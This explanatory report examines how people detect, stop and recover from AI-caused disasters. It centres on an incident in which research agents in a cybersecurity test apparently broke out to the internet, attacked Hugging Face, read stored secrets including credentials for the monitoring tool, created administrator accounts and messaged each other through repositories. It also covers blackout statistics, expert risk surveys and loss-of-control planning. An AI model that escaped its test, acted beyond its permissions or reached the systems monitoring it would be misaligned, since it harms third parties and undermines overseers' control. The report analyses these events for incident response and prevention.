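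False alarms make it hard to decide when to stop. Suppose pausing a test costs $50,000 and an incident that nobody stops costs $10 million. Pausing then makes sense if the alert has more than a 0.5% chance of being real. Staff who wait until an alert is more likely real than false are using a threshold of 50%, which is 100 times as high.

OpenAI has since moved towards the lower threshold. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting worrying behaviour. It expects staff paged for a severe alert to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI also says its current monitoring, which examines the models' written reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That claim is plausible, but OpenAI made it after learning what to look for.

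### Tracing the harm to an AI system

A victim often sees only network addresses, stolen passwords and the attacker's commands. Hugging Face could tell that an autonomous agent system had attacked it, but not which model the agents used. Its staff first tried to examine more than 17,000 recorded events with commercial AI models, but the models' safety filters blocked the work because the records contained real attack commands. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own computers and finished in hours what would usually take days, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

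OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. It found the connection between the attack and its own agents three days later, when its staff discovered Hugging Face passwords and keys among files the agents had stored on another company's service. Until then, each company had only part of the evidence. A developer could find such a connection sooner by searching its own agents' records whenever another company reports an attack by an unknown AI system.

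Responders can't wait for a full explanation before they act, because it takes much longer than finding the source. METR estimates that a complete investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and had to rely heavily on AI to read the agents' records. They didn't assess how OpenAI detected or handled the incident, so the account of its delays rests mainly on the company's own report.

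### Cutting off access

| Who can act | What they can stop | What may delay them |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The agent's accounts, tools and network connection | Staff may depend on the agent or not know everything it can reach |
| Developer | A hosted model, for one customer or for all | The harm may be visible only to the customer |
| Cloud provider | The computers that run the agent | It may not know what its customers' programs are doing |
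| Government | It can order or coordinate action by the others | Officials need information and legal authority, and rarely control the system themselves |

Hugging Face cut the agents off from its network and contacted Modal, a cloud company, to shut them out of a customer's system they were using as a base. It also reported the attack to law enforcement. The best-documented government action came weeks later, when the Alabama attorney general's office subpoenaed OpenAI, Axios reports.

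On July 19, OpenAI took about five and a half hours after the alert to stop the first runs. During that time, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the tool that had raised the alert. An attacker with those credentials might be able to interfere with monitoring, so agents should not have access to the systems that monitor them.

Stopping an agent doesn't undo what it has already changed. OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, and they disabled 311 software repositories that the agents had used for messages. Another agent or a human attacker might otherwise have used the accounts later.

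### Hosted and open-weight models

A hosted model runs on computers that its developer owns or rents, so the developer can block one customer, remove one feature or suspend the whole model. This is much harder with an open-weight model, because other people run their own copies. The developer can publish a warning or a corrected version, but each operator decides whether to stop using the old one.

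Suppose 5,000 organisations run an open-weight model with a dangerous fault, and 95% of them stop within a week of a warning. The other 250 would still be running it. A cloud provider could shut down any of these copies that it could identify on its own computers. Criminals using the model deliberately would have no reason to respond to the warning.

Even a developer with full control of a model can have trouble finding every copy. OpenAI never released the research model that drove the attack. By July 23, staff had reported that all work with that family of models had stopped, but OpenAI later found another little-used version and shut it down on July 29. A list of where each version is running would make finding them faster.

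Open-weight models also have an advantage during an incident, because no outside company can suspend them while an organisation such as a hospital is relying on them. Hugging Face recommends having one tested and ready before an attack, which also keeps passwords and other evidence inside the organisation. However, outside companies also cannot suspend an open-weight model that a criminal is using to carry out an attack.

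### Warning others who are exposed

Victims can warn others before they know who is responsible. On July 16, Hugging Face advised its users to replace their access keys and check their accounts for unusual activity. OpenAI told Hugging Face about its agents' role on the day it discovered the link, and told the public a day later. Most of the roughly ten days between the intrusion and OpenAI's confirmation therefore went into finding the link, so a stricter duty to disclose it would have saved little time.

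If OpenAI had treated the June 27 alert as a critical safety incident, California's usual 15-day reporting deadline would have fallen on July 12, when the agents were already inside Hugging Face. A report within 15 days can help officials warn other users about a shared weakness, but arrives too late to help stop a fast-moving attack.

Developers can also warn the makers of affected software. OpenAI did this on July 6, the day after it discovered that agents had taken over its internal software service. A utility or hospital might need a similar warning if it uses the same AI agent as an organisation that has just had an accident, even if its own copy seems to work normally.

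### Restoring service

OpenAI's first repair shows the danger of restarting too soon. On July 5 and 6, the company replaced the service the agents had taken over and blocked the weaknesses it had found. It restarted cybersecurity tests on July 7, and agents reached the internet just after midnight.

After the repair, the agents still had a reason to look for a way out. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and OpenAI found that these 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Some agents had enough computing time to keep trying for days. Restarting the same test after fixing one weakness gave them a chance to find another.

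After July 20, OpenAI required a separate decision before each kind of work could resume, along with tighter network limits and monitoring. An operator can also restore an agent's abilities in steps. For example, a hospital could first let an agent read patient records, then let it suggest changes, and later let it make them. This takes longer than restoring full access at once, but staff can compare the agent's suggestions with their own decisions before it can change any records.

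### Why people are too slow for some failures

| Event | Time |
|---|---|
| Final fall in the E-Mini before trading halted in 2010 | 14 seconds |
| First recorded loss of generation to the loss of Spain's last link with France in 2025 | 27 seconds |
| OpenAI's new target for notifying staff and deciding whether to pause | Up to 1 hour |
| OpenAI's alert on July 19 to the first stopped runs | 5 hours 34 minutes |
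| Hugging Face's detection of the attack to its end | About 2 days |
| OpenAI's alert on June 27 to its decision to stop the test on July 19 | 22 days |

The response on July 19 took more than 700 times as long as the main part of the Spanish collapse. Even the one-hour target would be far too slow for a failing grid. If an AI agent switched off many power stations at once, disconnecting it an hour later might keep it from disrupting the repairs, but it wouldn't prevent the blackout. The automatic devices described earlier, such as protective relays and trading halts, have to contain the harm in the first few seconds.

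People have more time to stop an AI system when it has to prepare before it can do serious harm. The agents took about 13 hours to go from running commands on one Hugging Face server to controlling several groups of servers, so a response within an hour could have prevented most of the spread. A large cyberattack on a power grid would need similar preparation. Fast human response is therefore most useful against intrusions, slow errors and faults that repeat.

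### Limits set in advance

An operator can reduce the damage from a slow response by limiting what an agent can do. Stix and colleagues propose restricting an AI system's tools, its permissions and where people use it. At Hugging Face, a single powerful credential gave access to several groups of servers, and the company has since replaced shared access with narrower permissions. The company's main production database accepted connections only from approved addresses, and the agents tried twice to enter it and failed.

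A cap on spending or on the number of actions per hour limits the harm even if nobody is watching. Suppose a faulty agent places a $200 order every second. If staff take an hour to stop it, it spends $720,000. A cap of $5,000 an hour would block it after 25 orders. But 1,200 agents, each with that cap, could spend $6 million in that hour, so the operator also needs a cap for the whole group.

Caps work badly when a single action can do great damage, such as deleting a database or opening an important breaker on a power grid. Requiring human approval works better for these actions. The database or breaker controls should reject any command that lacks approval, because an agent that decides when to request approval may fail to do so.

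People can't approve every action an agent takes. The 17,600 actions at Hugging Face came to nearly three a minute, day and night, and a reviewer approving each one would soon stop reading carefully. OpenAI offers customers a second model that reviews commands needing special permission and can block them or ask the user. In preliminary tests, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run the company checked. It could still miss some of the agent's mistakes if the two models make similar errors.

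### When suspension does harm

Stopping a model can hurt people who depend on it. If a developer suspends a widely used hosted model, every product that relies on it may fail on the same day. This is a common-cause failure even if the developer intended it. For example, if one hospital's agent caused the incident, suspending the model would also take it away from a hospital on another continent where it was working well.

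Suppose 2,000 hospitals use a model that has started to make dangerous errors in patient records. Leaving it on causes an average of $2,000 in harm per hospital each hour, while suspending it causes $5,000 because staff have to work without it. Suspension would cost $10 million an hour to prevent $4 million in harm. If every hospital had practised a manual method that cut this cost to $1,000, suspension would cost $2 million an hour in total and be the better choice. A manual alternative is therefore valuable even if the hospital never uses it, because it lets a developer stop the model sooner.

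The developer may also be able to take measures short of suspending the model everywhere, such as blocking only the affected hospital's agent, or stopping all agents from changing records while still letting them answer questions. Narrow measures are less disruptive, but they may fail if the developer has underestimated how far the fault extends. When agents share information or access, stopping them one at a time also lets the others continue in the meantime.

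Stopping an AI system in the middle of a task can be dangerous. An agent stopped while moving a hospital's records to a new system might leave half in each place, so staff would need a way to finish the job or restore the old copy. Designers can prepare by dividing the work into small steps that each leave the records usable. For equipment such as a medicine pump, a separate device should take over when the agent disconnects.

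The Hugging Face incident provides little evidence about how much disruption stopping an AI system causes. OpenAI stopped internal tests and a research model that the public had never used, and reported no effect on the availability of its products. The commercial version of GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran with safeguards that the tests had left out, stayed available. Suspending that version might have disrupted many firms without stopping the research model responsible for most of the attack.

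The objection therefore applies most strongly to suspending a whole model because of one customer's problem. It is a much weaker reason to delay cutting off a single agent that has gone beyond its permissions, especially one that nobody outside its developer relies on.

### Emergency plans and exercises

Published plans concentrate on AI systems that escape human control. Gruetzemacher (2026) argues that researchers have written a great deal about preventing this but very little about what to do once it happens. His framework covers containing the system, neutralising the threat, and preparing infrastructure and institutions to withstand the damage. In the RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) advise governments and developers to strengthen their safety cultures and build security into systems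 from the start.

Countries can also adapt their existing plans for other disasters. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) proposes building on China's emergency-management system, which has had a single national framework since the early 2000s. Officials would not have to create a new chain of command during a crisis, but an official who knows how to respond to floods would still need technical advice on which AI systems to disconnect.

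RAND also runs "Day After AGI" exercises, named for artificial general intelligence, or AI with broadly human-level abilities. Participants play senior US national security officials and recommend a response to a crisis involving advanced AI. Such exercises can reveal disagreements about who has the authority to act, though they focus more on national crises than on a blackout in one city.

In a confined disaster, utility control room operators or hospital managers would make many of the first decisions. They would need a list of the systems that use the model, permission to disconnect them, and a contact at the developer who answers at night. A utility could test these arrangements by switching off its AI agent at a quiet time and measuring how long staff need to take over running the network.

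## How often confined disasters happen and whether they add up

AI has caused too few disasters for anyone to calculate how often they happen. Blackouts are the best substitute, because utilities and regulators have recorded them for decades. The records show that a grid can go many years without a huge blackout and still be likely to have one eventually.

### How large blackouts can get

Some quantities, such as people's heights, never stray far from the average, but blackout sizes vary enormously. According to Kornbluth, Cwilich and colleagues (2020), in *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid*, Carreras, Dobson and colleagues found that blackout sizes in real grids follow a power law. This means that the chance of a blackout falls with its size in a regular way:

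chance of a blackout of at least size s = constant ÷ s^α

The smaller α is, the more common very large blackouts are. If α is 1, a blackout ten times as large is ten times as rare. *Blackouts, risk, and fat-tailed distributions* reports an α of 1 for the power lost in North American blackouts.

Suppose a grid has ten blackouts a year of at least 100 megawatts, one of which reaches 1,000 megawatts. These figures fit both a power law with α = 1, which has a heavy tail, and an exponential distribution, which has a thin one.

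| Size of blackout | Heavy tail | Thin tail |
|---|---|---|
| At least 100 megawatts | 10 a year | 10 a year |
| At least 1,000 megawatts | Once a year | Once a year |
| At least 10,000 megawatts | Once in 10 years | Once in 10 billion years |
| At least 50,000 megawatts | Once in 50 years | Practically never |

Twenty years without a 50,000-megawatt blackout is only weak evidence that the tail is thin, because a grid with the heavy tail has a 67% chance of going that long without one. An engineer who first thought the two tails equally likely should raise the probability of the thin one to only about 60%. A single 10,000-megawatt blackout would be far more informative, because it would practically rule out the thin tail.

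Cyberattacks pose the same problem. McDonnell reported in March 2026 that there had been no large-scale breach of the US grid, but this is weak evidence about how bad the first one would be.

The value of α varies by country and by how outage size is measured. *Revisiting and modeling power-law distributions in empirical outage data of power systems* (2023) collects earlier results. When size is measured by the energy customers didn't receive, these results are equivalent to an α of about 0.6 in New Zealand, 0.8 in China and 0.7 in Europe. When it is measured by power lost, α is about 0.7 in Norway and 1.1 in Europe.

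These differences affect which blackouts do the most total harm. *Blackouts, risk, and fat-tailed distributions* concludes that large blackouts carry much more risk than small ones. With α = 1, this is true only if costs grow faster than size. If costs grow in proportion to size, a blackout ten times as large is also ten times as rare, so it adds the same average harm. With α = 0.7, it is only five times as rare, so it adds twice as much.

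Researchers disagree about why the tail is heavy. Carreras and colleagues suggested that grids drift towards a critical state, in which each failure causes about one more. Growing demand pushes equipment closer to its limits, and blackouts prompt upgrades that relieve the strain for a while. *Blackouts, risk, and fat-tailed distributions* questions this explanation because the times between North American blackouts don't follow the pattern it predicts.

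*Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids* (2020) attributes the heavy tail to cities. A few cities are far larger than the rest, so a failure that cuts off one of them causes a huge blackout. The number of customers affected by US blackouts and the populations of US cities have very similar values of α. This is good evidence for a connection, though the match could be a coincidence.

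In some simulations, blackouts are either very small or cover a large part of the grid, with few in between, which is a more serious challenge to the power law. Kornbluth and colleagues reconcile the two by showing that the distribution of blackout sizes depends on how much overload the lines can tolerate and how overloaded lines fail. If a real grid behaved like those simulations, its operators might see no medium-sized blackouts to warn them of a huge one.

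### What 272 experts expect

Experts can consider dangers that have no historical record, but their estimates are hard to check. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 AI experts from 37 countries. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The survey had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three.

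For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 points among the five severity levels described earlier, based on how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. They did this once for "business as usual" and once for a future with practical, cost-effective safeguards. The highest level starts at a million deaths or $100 billion in losses.

| Risk | Catastrophic, business as usual | Catastrophic, with safeguards |
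|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Competition between AI developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

The average severity for weapons and cyberattacks was 3.49 out of 5, between "substantial" and "severe". The experts gave catastrophic harm a probability of 21%. Together, these figures imply that they gave severe harm, which covers most city-sized disasters, a probability between 7% and 55%.

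None of these figures is the probability of a blackout. The category of weapons and cyberattacks also includes biological weapons and military drones, and the survey put utilities in the same sector as shops and transport companies. Readers also can't simply combine the figures for different risks. Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm. If those risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least 85%, but Saeri and colleagues warn that catastrophes are likely to be correlated, and they didn't estimate a combined figure.

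The 95% confidence interval for the panel's average of 21% runs from 15.1% to 27.5%, but individual experts disagreed sharply about the chance of catastrophic harm. They disagreed most about risks with little history, such as AI systems that pursue their own goals, and less about those with a track record, such as cybercrime.

Several experts also had trouble with the scale. One asked where to put a loss in the gap between $10 billion and $100 billion. The same expert pointed out that if a million software engineers, each earning $100,000 a year, lost a year's work, the harm would count as catastrophic even if society as a whole were flourishing. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the examples at each level may not be equally bad, since permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

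MIT FutureTech also left unclear whether small harms count together. It asked how likely each level of harm was "to occur from" a risk over five years, which could mean harm from one event or the total. One expert put the threshold for catastrophe at $20 billion a year, or $100 billion over five years, and wrote that cyberattacks using AI already exceeded it. On that reading, thousands of confined attacks could make up a catastrophe even if none were unusually large. The 21% figure therefore mixes fears of one huge event with expectations of many smaller ones.

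The panel may also have been more worried than other experts. Some members nominated themselves, and all rated risks in their own specialities. Forecasting tournaments have produced far lower probabilities for catastrophe by 2030, from 0.01% to 0.35%, but one tournament counted only events with more than about 800 million deaths. The survey is better evidence that specialists take very large harms seriously than of how likely those harms are.

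### What incident databases can add

Public databases of AI incidents collect accounts of harm, mostly from news reports. They are useful for discovering new kinds of failure and spotting those that recur in different places. But they can't show how often AI systems fail, because nobody knows how many systems are in use or how many failures go unreported.

Suppose a database records 100 incidents one year and 300 the next. If AI use grew fivefold over the same period, recorded incidents per use fell by 40%. If journalists also became twice as likely to report each incident, the true rate fell by 70%. Total harm could still have risen, because AI was used more.

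Databases also leave out near misses, which companies have little reason to publicise. Compulsory reporting to a regulator would help with this. The records are too short to show much about the largest events, and only time or evidence from older technologies can help with that.

### Disasters that overlap

Confined disasters can do more total harm when they happen at the same time, because places share the resources they need to recover. Suppose ten cities rely on the same repair crews, which can restore power to one city a week. If the blackouts happen months apart, each lasts a week, and the total is ten city-weeks without power. If all ten begin on the same day, the last city waits ten weeks, and the total is 55 city-weeks.

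Disasters can overlap without sharing a cause. If a country has two a year at random times, and each lasts a week, about 7% of them overlap with another. If it has ten a year, about 32% do. A fivefold rise in frequency therefore produces about 20 times as many overlapping disasters, so AI could strain a country's emergency services by making disasters more frequent, even if it made no single disaster worse.

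Confined disasters are far more likely to overlap when the affected systems share a weakness. In June 2017, malicious software called NotPetya spread from Ukraine to companies around the world. AI had no role in the attack. BlueDot Impact's *How AI could enable critical infrastructure collapse* puts the damage at more than $10 billion and says the software stopped the shipping company Maersk for a week. Maersk had about a fifth of the world's shipping capacity, so an attack that began in Ukraine disrupted ports on several continents.

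### Damage that accumulates

Repeated disasters can also wear down a society's ability to recover, even if they never overlap. Suppose a region has ten spare transformers and receives two new ones a year. It will always have a spare if it loses one a year, but if it loses four, it will run out after five years. The next loss could then leave a town without power for months, even though the earlier ones did little harm.

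In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh applies this reasoning to civilisation as a whole. Kasirzadeh contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, such as a takeover by a superintelligent AI, with an "accumulative" one. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken economies, governments and public trust until one more shock causes a collapse from which humanity can't recover.

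Her example is set in 2040. Years of manipulation, insecure devices, surveillance, unemployment and violations of rights have left societies fragile. AI-driven cyberattacks then black out power grids on three continents. Markets crash. Riots break out among people who no longer trust official information, and they resist attempts to restore order. Governments are too busy with their own crises to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

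In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, Bales (2025) similarly argues that AI will cause several kinds of harm, that these harms will make one another much worse, and that together they could amount to an existential catastrophe. For example, a blackout might do $1 billion in damage and a disinformation campaign $500 million, but together they might do $4 billion if false reports kept repair crews away. The argument depends on whether such interactions are common and strong. Bales claims only that the danger is plausible enough to study, and he deliberately leaves out possible benefits such as better cyber defences.

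One objection Kasirzadeh considers is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic shows that a crisis can spread from one region to the whole world, but it is poor evidence that such a crisis would be permanent, because world output passed its 2019 level within two years.

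The second objection is that nobody could track so many small effects or predict how they will combine. Kasirzadeh sees this complexity as a reason to build better monitoring and test the idea with simulations. But her paper doesn't establish where the critical thresholds are, so almost any bad decade could look like the lead-up to a collapse.

The size of the final shock also weakens her scenario. Simultaneous blackouts on three continents would be an enormous disaster even for a healthy society, so they don't show that the harm depends on society already being fragile. A stronger case for accumulation would show an ordinary shock, such as a week-long blackout in one city, causing a collapse that it wouldn't have caused ten years earlier.

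The main disagreement is about whether societies repair damage faster than it builds up. Kasirzadeh allows for partial recoveries but assumes fragility increases overall. In the transformer example, the outcome would change completely if the region responded to its losses by ordering five transformers a year instead of two.

### Military retaliation

A confined cyberattack could grow into a much larger disaster if the victim responded with force. The possibility of such a response also discourages attacks, and GovAI argues that it deters the most capable states from attacking the US grid.

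Suppose an attack is worth $2 billion to a state, and retaliation would cost it $10 billion. The attack makes financial sense only if the chance of retaliation is below 20%. If AI made attacks harder to trace and lowered that chance from 50% to 10%, the state would no longer have a financial reason to hold back. Deterrence is also weaker against small attacks, because the victim has less reason to risk a war over a few hours without power. Deterrence may therefore prevent huge attacks while leaving confined ones fairly common.

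Past cases suggest that cyberattacks alone seldom lead to military force. Poland didn't respond with force to the December 2025 attacks on its energy sites, although it blamed a group linked to Russia's security service. In May 2019, Israel bombed a building in Gaza that it said housed Hamas hackers, but the two sides were already exchanging fire. None of these cyberattacks caused mass deaths, so they show little about how a government would respond to one that did.

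Attacks by AI agents also risk provoking retaliation against the wrong country. Hugging Face didn't know whose agents had attacked it in July 2026 until OpenAI told it. If agents like these had reached a power grid during an international crisis, officials might have suspected a foreign government. A quick way for AI developers to report attacks by their own systems to governments could prevent such retaliation.

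Deterrence also has little effect on accidents. An agent that attacks without orders can't weigh the consequences for a state, and a faulty controller would fail the same way whatever punishment was threatened.

### Loss of public trust

People's reactions can spread a disruption to places that the original failure never reached. In May 2021, criminals used ransomware to attack Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to much of the eastern United States. The attack hit the company's business computers, not the pipeline's equipment as BlueDot Impact says, and the company shut the pipeline as a precaution. Drivers rushed to fill their tanks, and some petrol stations ran dry even in parts of Florida that received most of their fuel by ship.

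Each driver acted reasonably, since anyone who waited might have found the pumps empty. Clear information about local supplies could have helped, but only if people believed it. Kasirzadeh's argument is most convincing here, because false news and earlier official mistakes could make the public less likely to follow advice that would contain a disaster.

People can also lose trust in a technology. In 1979, a partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania released little radiation and caused no known deaths, but it greatly increased public opposition to nuclear power. One expert in Saeri and colleagues' survey expected AI developers to want to avoid an "AI Three Mile Island" for this reason. A backlash could stop useful systems, but it could also force developers to fix dangerous ones.

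### Frequent disasters or rare ones

If confined disasters rarely grow into global ones, people who work on AI safety have to decide how to divide their effort between the two. They might concentrate on global disasters because these could do far more harm and may leave no chance to recover, or on confined ones because these are more likely, easier to study and often easier to prevent.

Suppose confined disasters will do $100 billion in damage over the next decade, and there is a 1% chance of a global disaster that would cost $100 trillion. The expected cost of the global disaster is $1 trillion, ten times as much. A programme that halved the damage from confined disasters would save $50 billion. A programme of the same cost aimed at the global disaster would save as much on average if it reduced the probability from 1% to 0.95%.

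A utility can count its blackouts, but nobody could measure such a small change in the probability of an event that has never happened. Supporters of work on global risks can reply that something can be important without being measurable, and that $100 trillion values human extinction far too low. So the disagreement is partly about how much people can do to reduce each danger. The survey can't settle it because Saeri and colleagues didn't ask their experts which measures would work.

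Kasirzadeh thinks researchers should study how social harms build up as carefully as they study superintelligent AI. She proposes separate bodies to monitor each sector and share what they learn, along with central oversight of the most advanced AI. Her proposal would make sense even if her accumulative scenario is unlikely, because the monitoring could also reveal a shared fault or a growing series of confined attacks.

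Some measures help against both kinds of disaster, but others help mainly against one.

| Measure | Confined disasters | Global disasters |
|---|---|---|
| Stop criminals from stealing or misusing AI models | Prevents attacks on single utilities | Makes simultaneous attacks harder |
| Practise running services by hand | Shortens local outages | Helps regions survive without outside help |
| Share repair crews and spare parts | Speeds up recovery | Does little if every region needs them |
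| Prepare to shut down AI agents quickly | Limits accidents and intrusions | May fail against a system that resists or has many copies |
| Study how to control much more capable AI | Has little immediate effect | Addresses loss of control directly |

The first two measures are good starting points for people who disagree about the larger question. Saeri and colleagues also favour safeguards in the models, since a single model could help with cyberattacks, disinformation and weapons. But a developer can't protect a hospital from a lightning strike or a badly set relay, so these safeguards don't replace local preparation.

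### Whether people learn from limited disasters

A confined disaster could make later ones less likely by showing people what to fix. After a blackout cut off about 30 million people in north-eastern North America in 1965, utilities created an organisation to set reliability standards. The standards were voluntary, and the same region had a larger blackout in 2003. In 2005, Congress passed a law that allowed regulators to make the standards compulsory.

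Texas took even longer to act. Cold weather disabled power stations there in 1989 and again in 2011, and federal investigators then recommended better protection against freezing. Many owners did too little, and the February 2021 blackout was far worse. The state then made such protection compulsory, and its grid operator got through a severe cold spell in December 2022 without ordering any power cuts. One storm isn't enough to prove that the rules worked, but the earlier failures show that voluntary advice achieved little.

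Governments and companies sometimes respond quickly to a disaster. Within three weeks of the Colonial Pipeline attack, the US government required major pipeline owners to report cyberattacks, having previously relied on voluntary guidelines. Nuclear companies set up an institute to inspect one another's plants within a year of Three Mile Island. They had a strong reason to, because an accident at one company could have turned the public against all of them. An expert in Saeri and colleagues' survey suggested that AI developers could set up a jointly owned insurer that would police its members in a similar way.

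Even a fast response may not reach everybody in time. In May 2017, the WannaCry ransomware disrupted hospitals in Britain's National Health Service. Bales puts the cost at £92 million. WannaCry exploited a Windows weakness that Microsoft had fixed two months earlier. Many computers still lacked the fix six weeks later, when NotPetya exploited the same weakness. NotPetya could also spread with stolen passwords, so installing the update would not have stopped it completely.

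Governments can also have difficulty learning from smaller incidents. CSIS's *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack* says the US government still needs to handle smaller cyberattacks better, particularly coordination between agencies and central leadership. Smaller incidents have given officials chances to practise but haven't solved the problem.

A contained disaster can also encourage complacency. If operators contain five small blackouts in a row, managers may conclude that they can spend less on reserves, although the operators may have been lucky. Investigators can guard against this by asking how close each event came to spreading and what would have happened under worse conditions.

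Other responses are forceful but badly designed. After a crash in the summer of 2015, China introduced market-wide trading halts, which seemed to make selling worse and were soon dropped. Something similar could happen after an AI disaster. If a government responded to an attack on one utility by requiring every utility to install the same AI monitoring program, it might prevent a repeat of that attack but create a shared weakness that could shut them all down.
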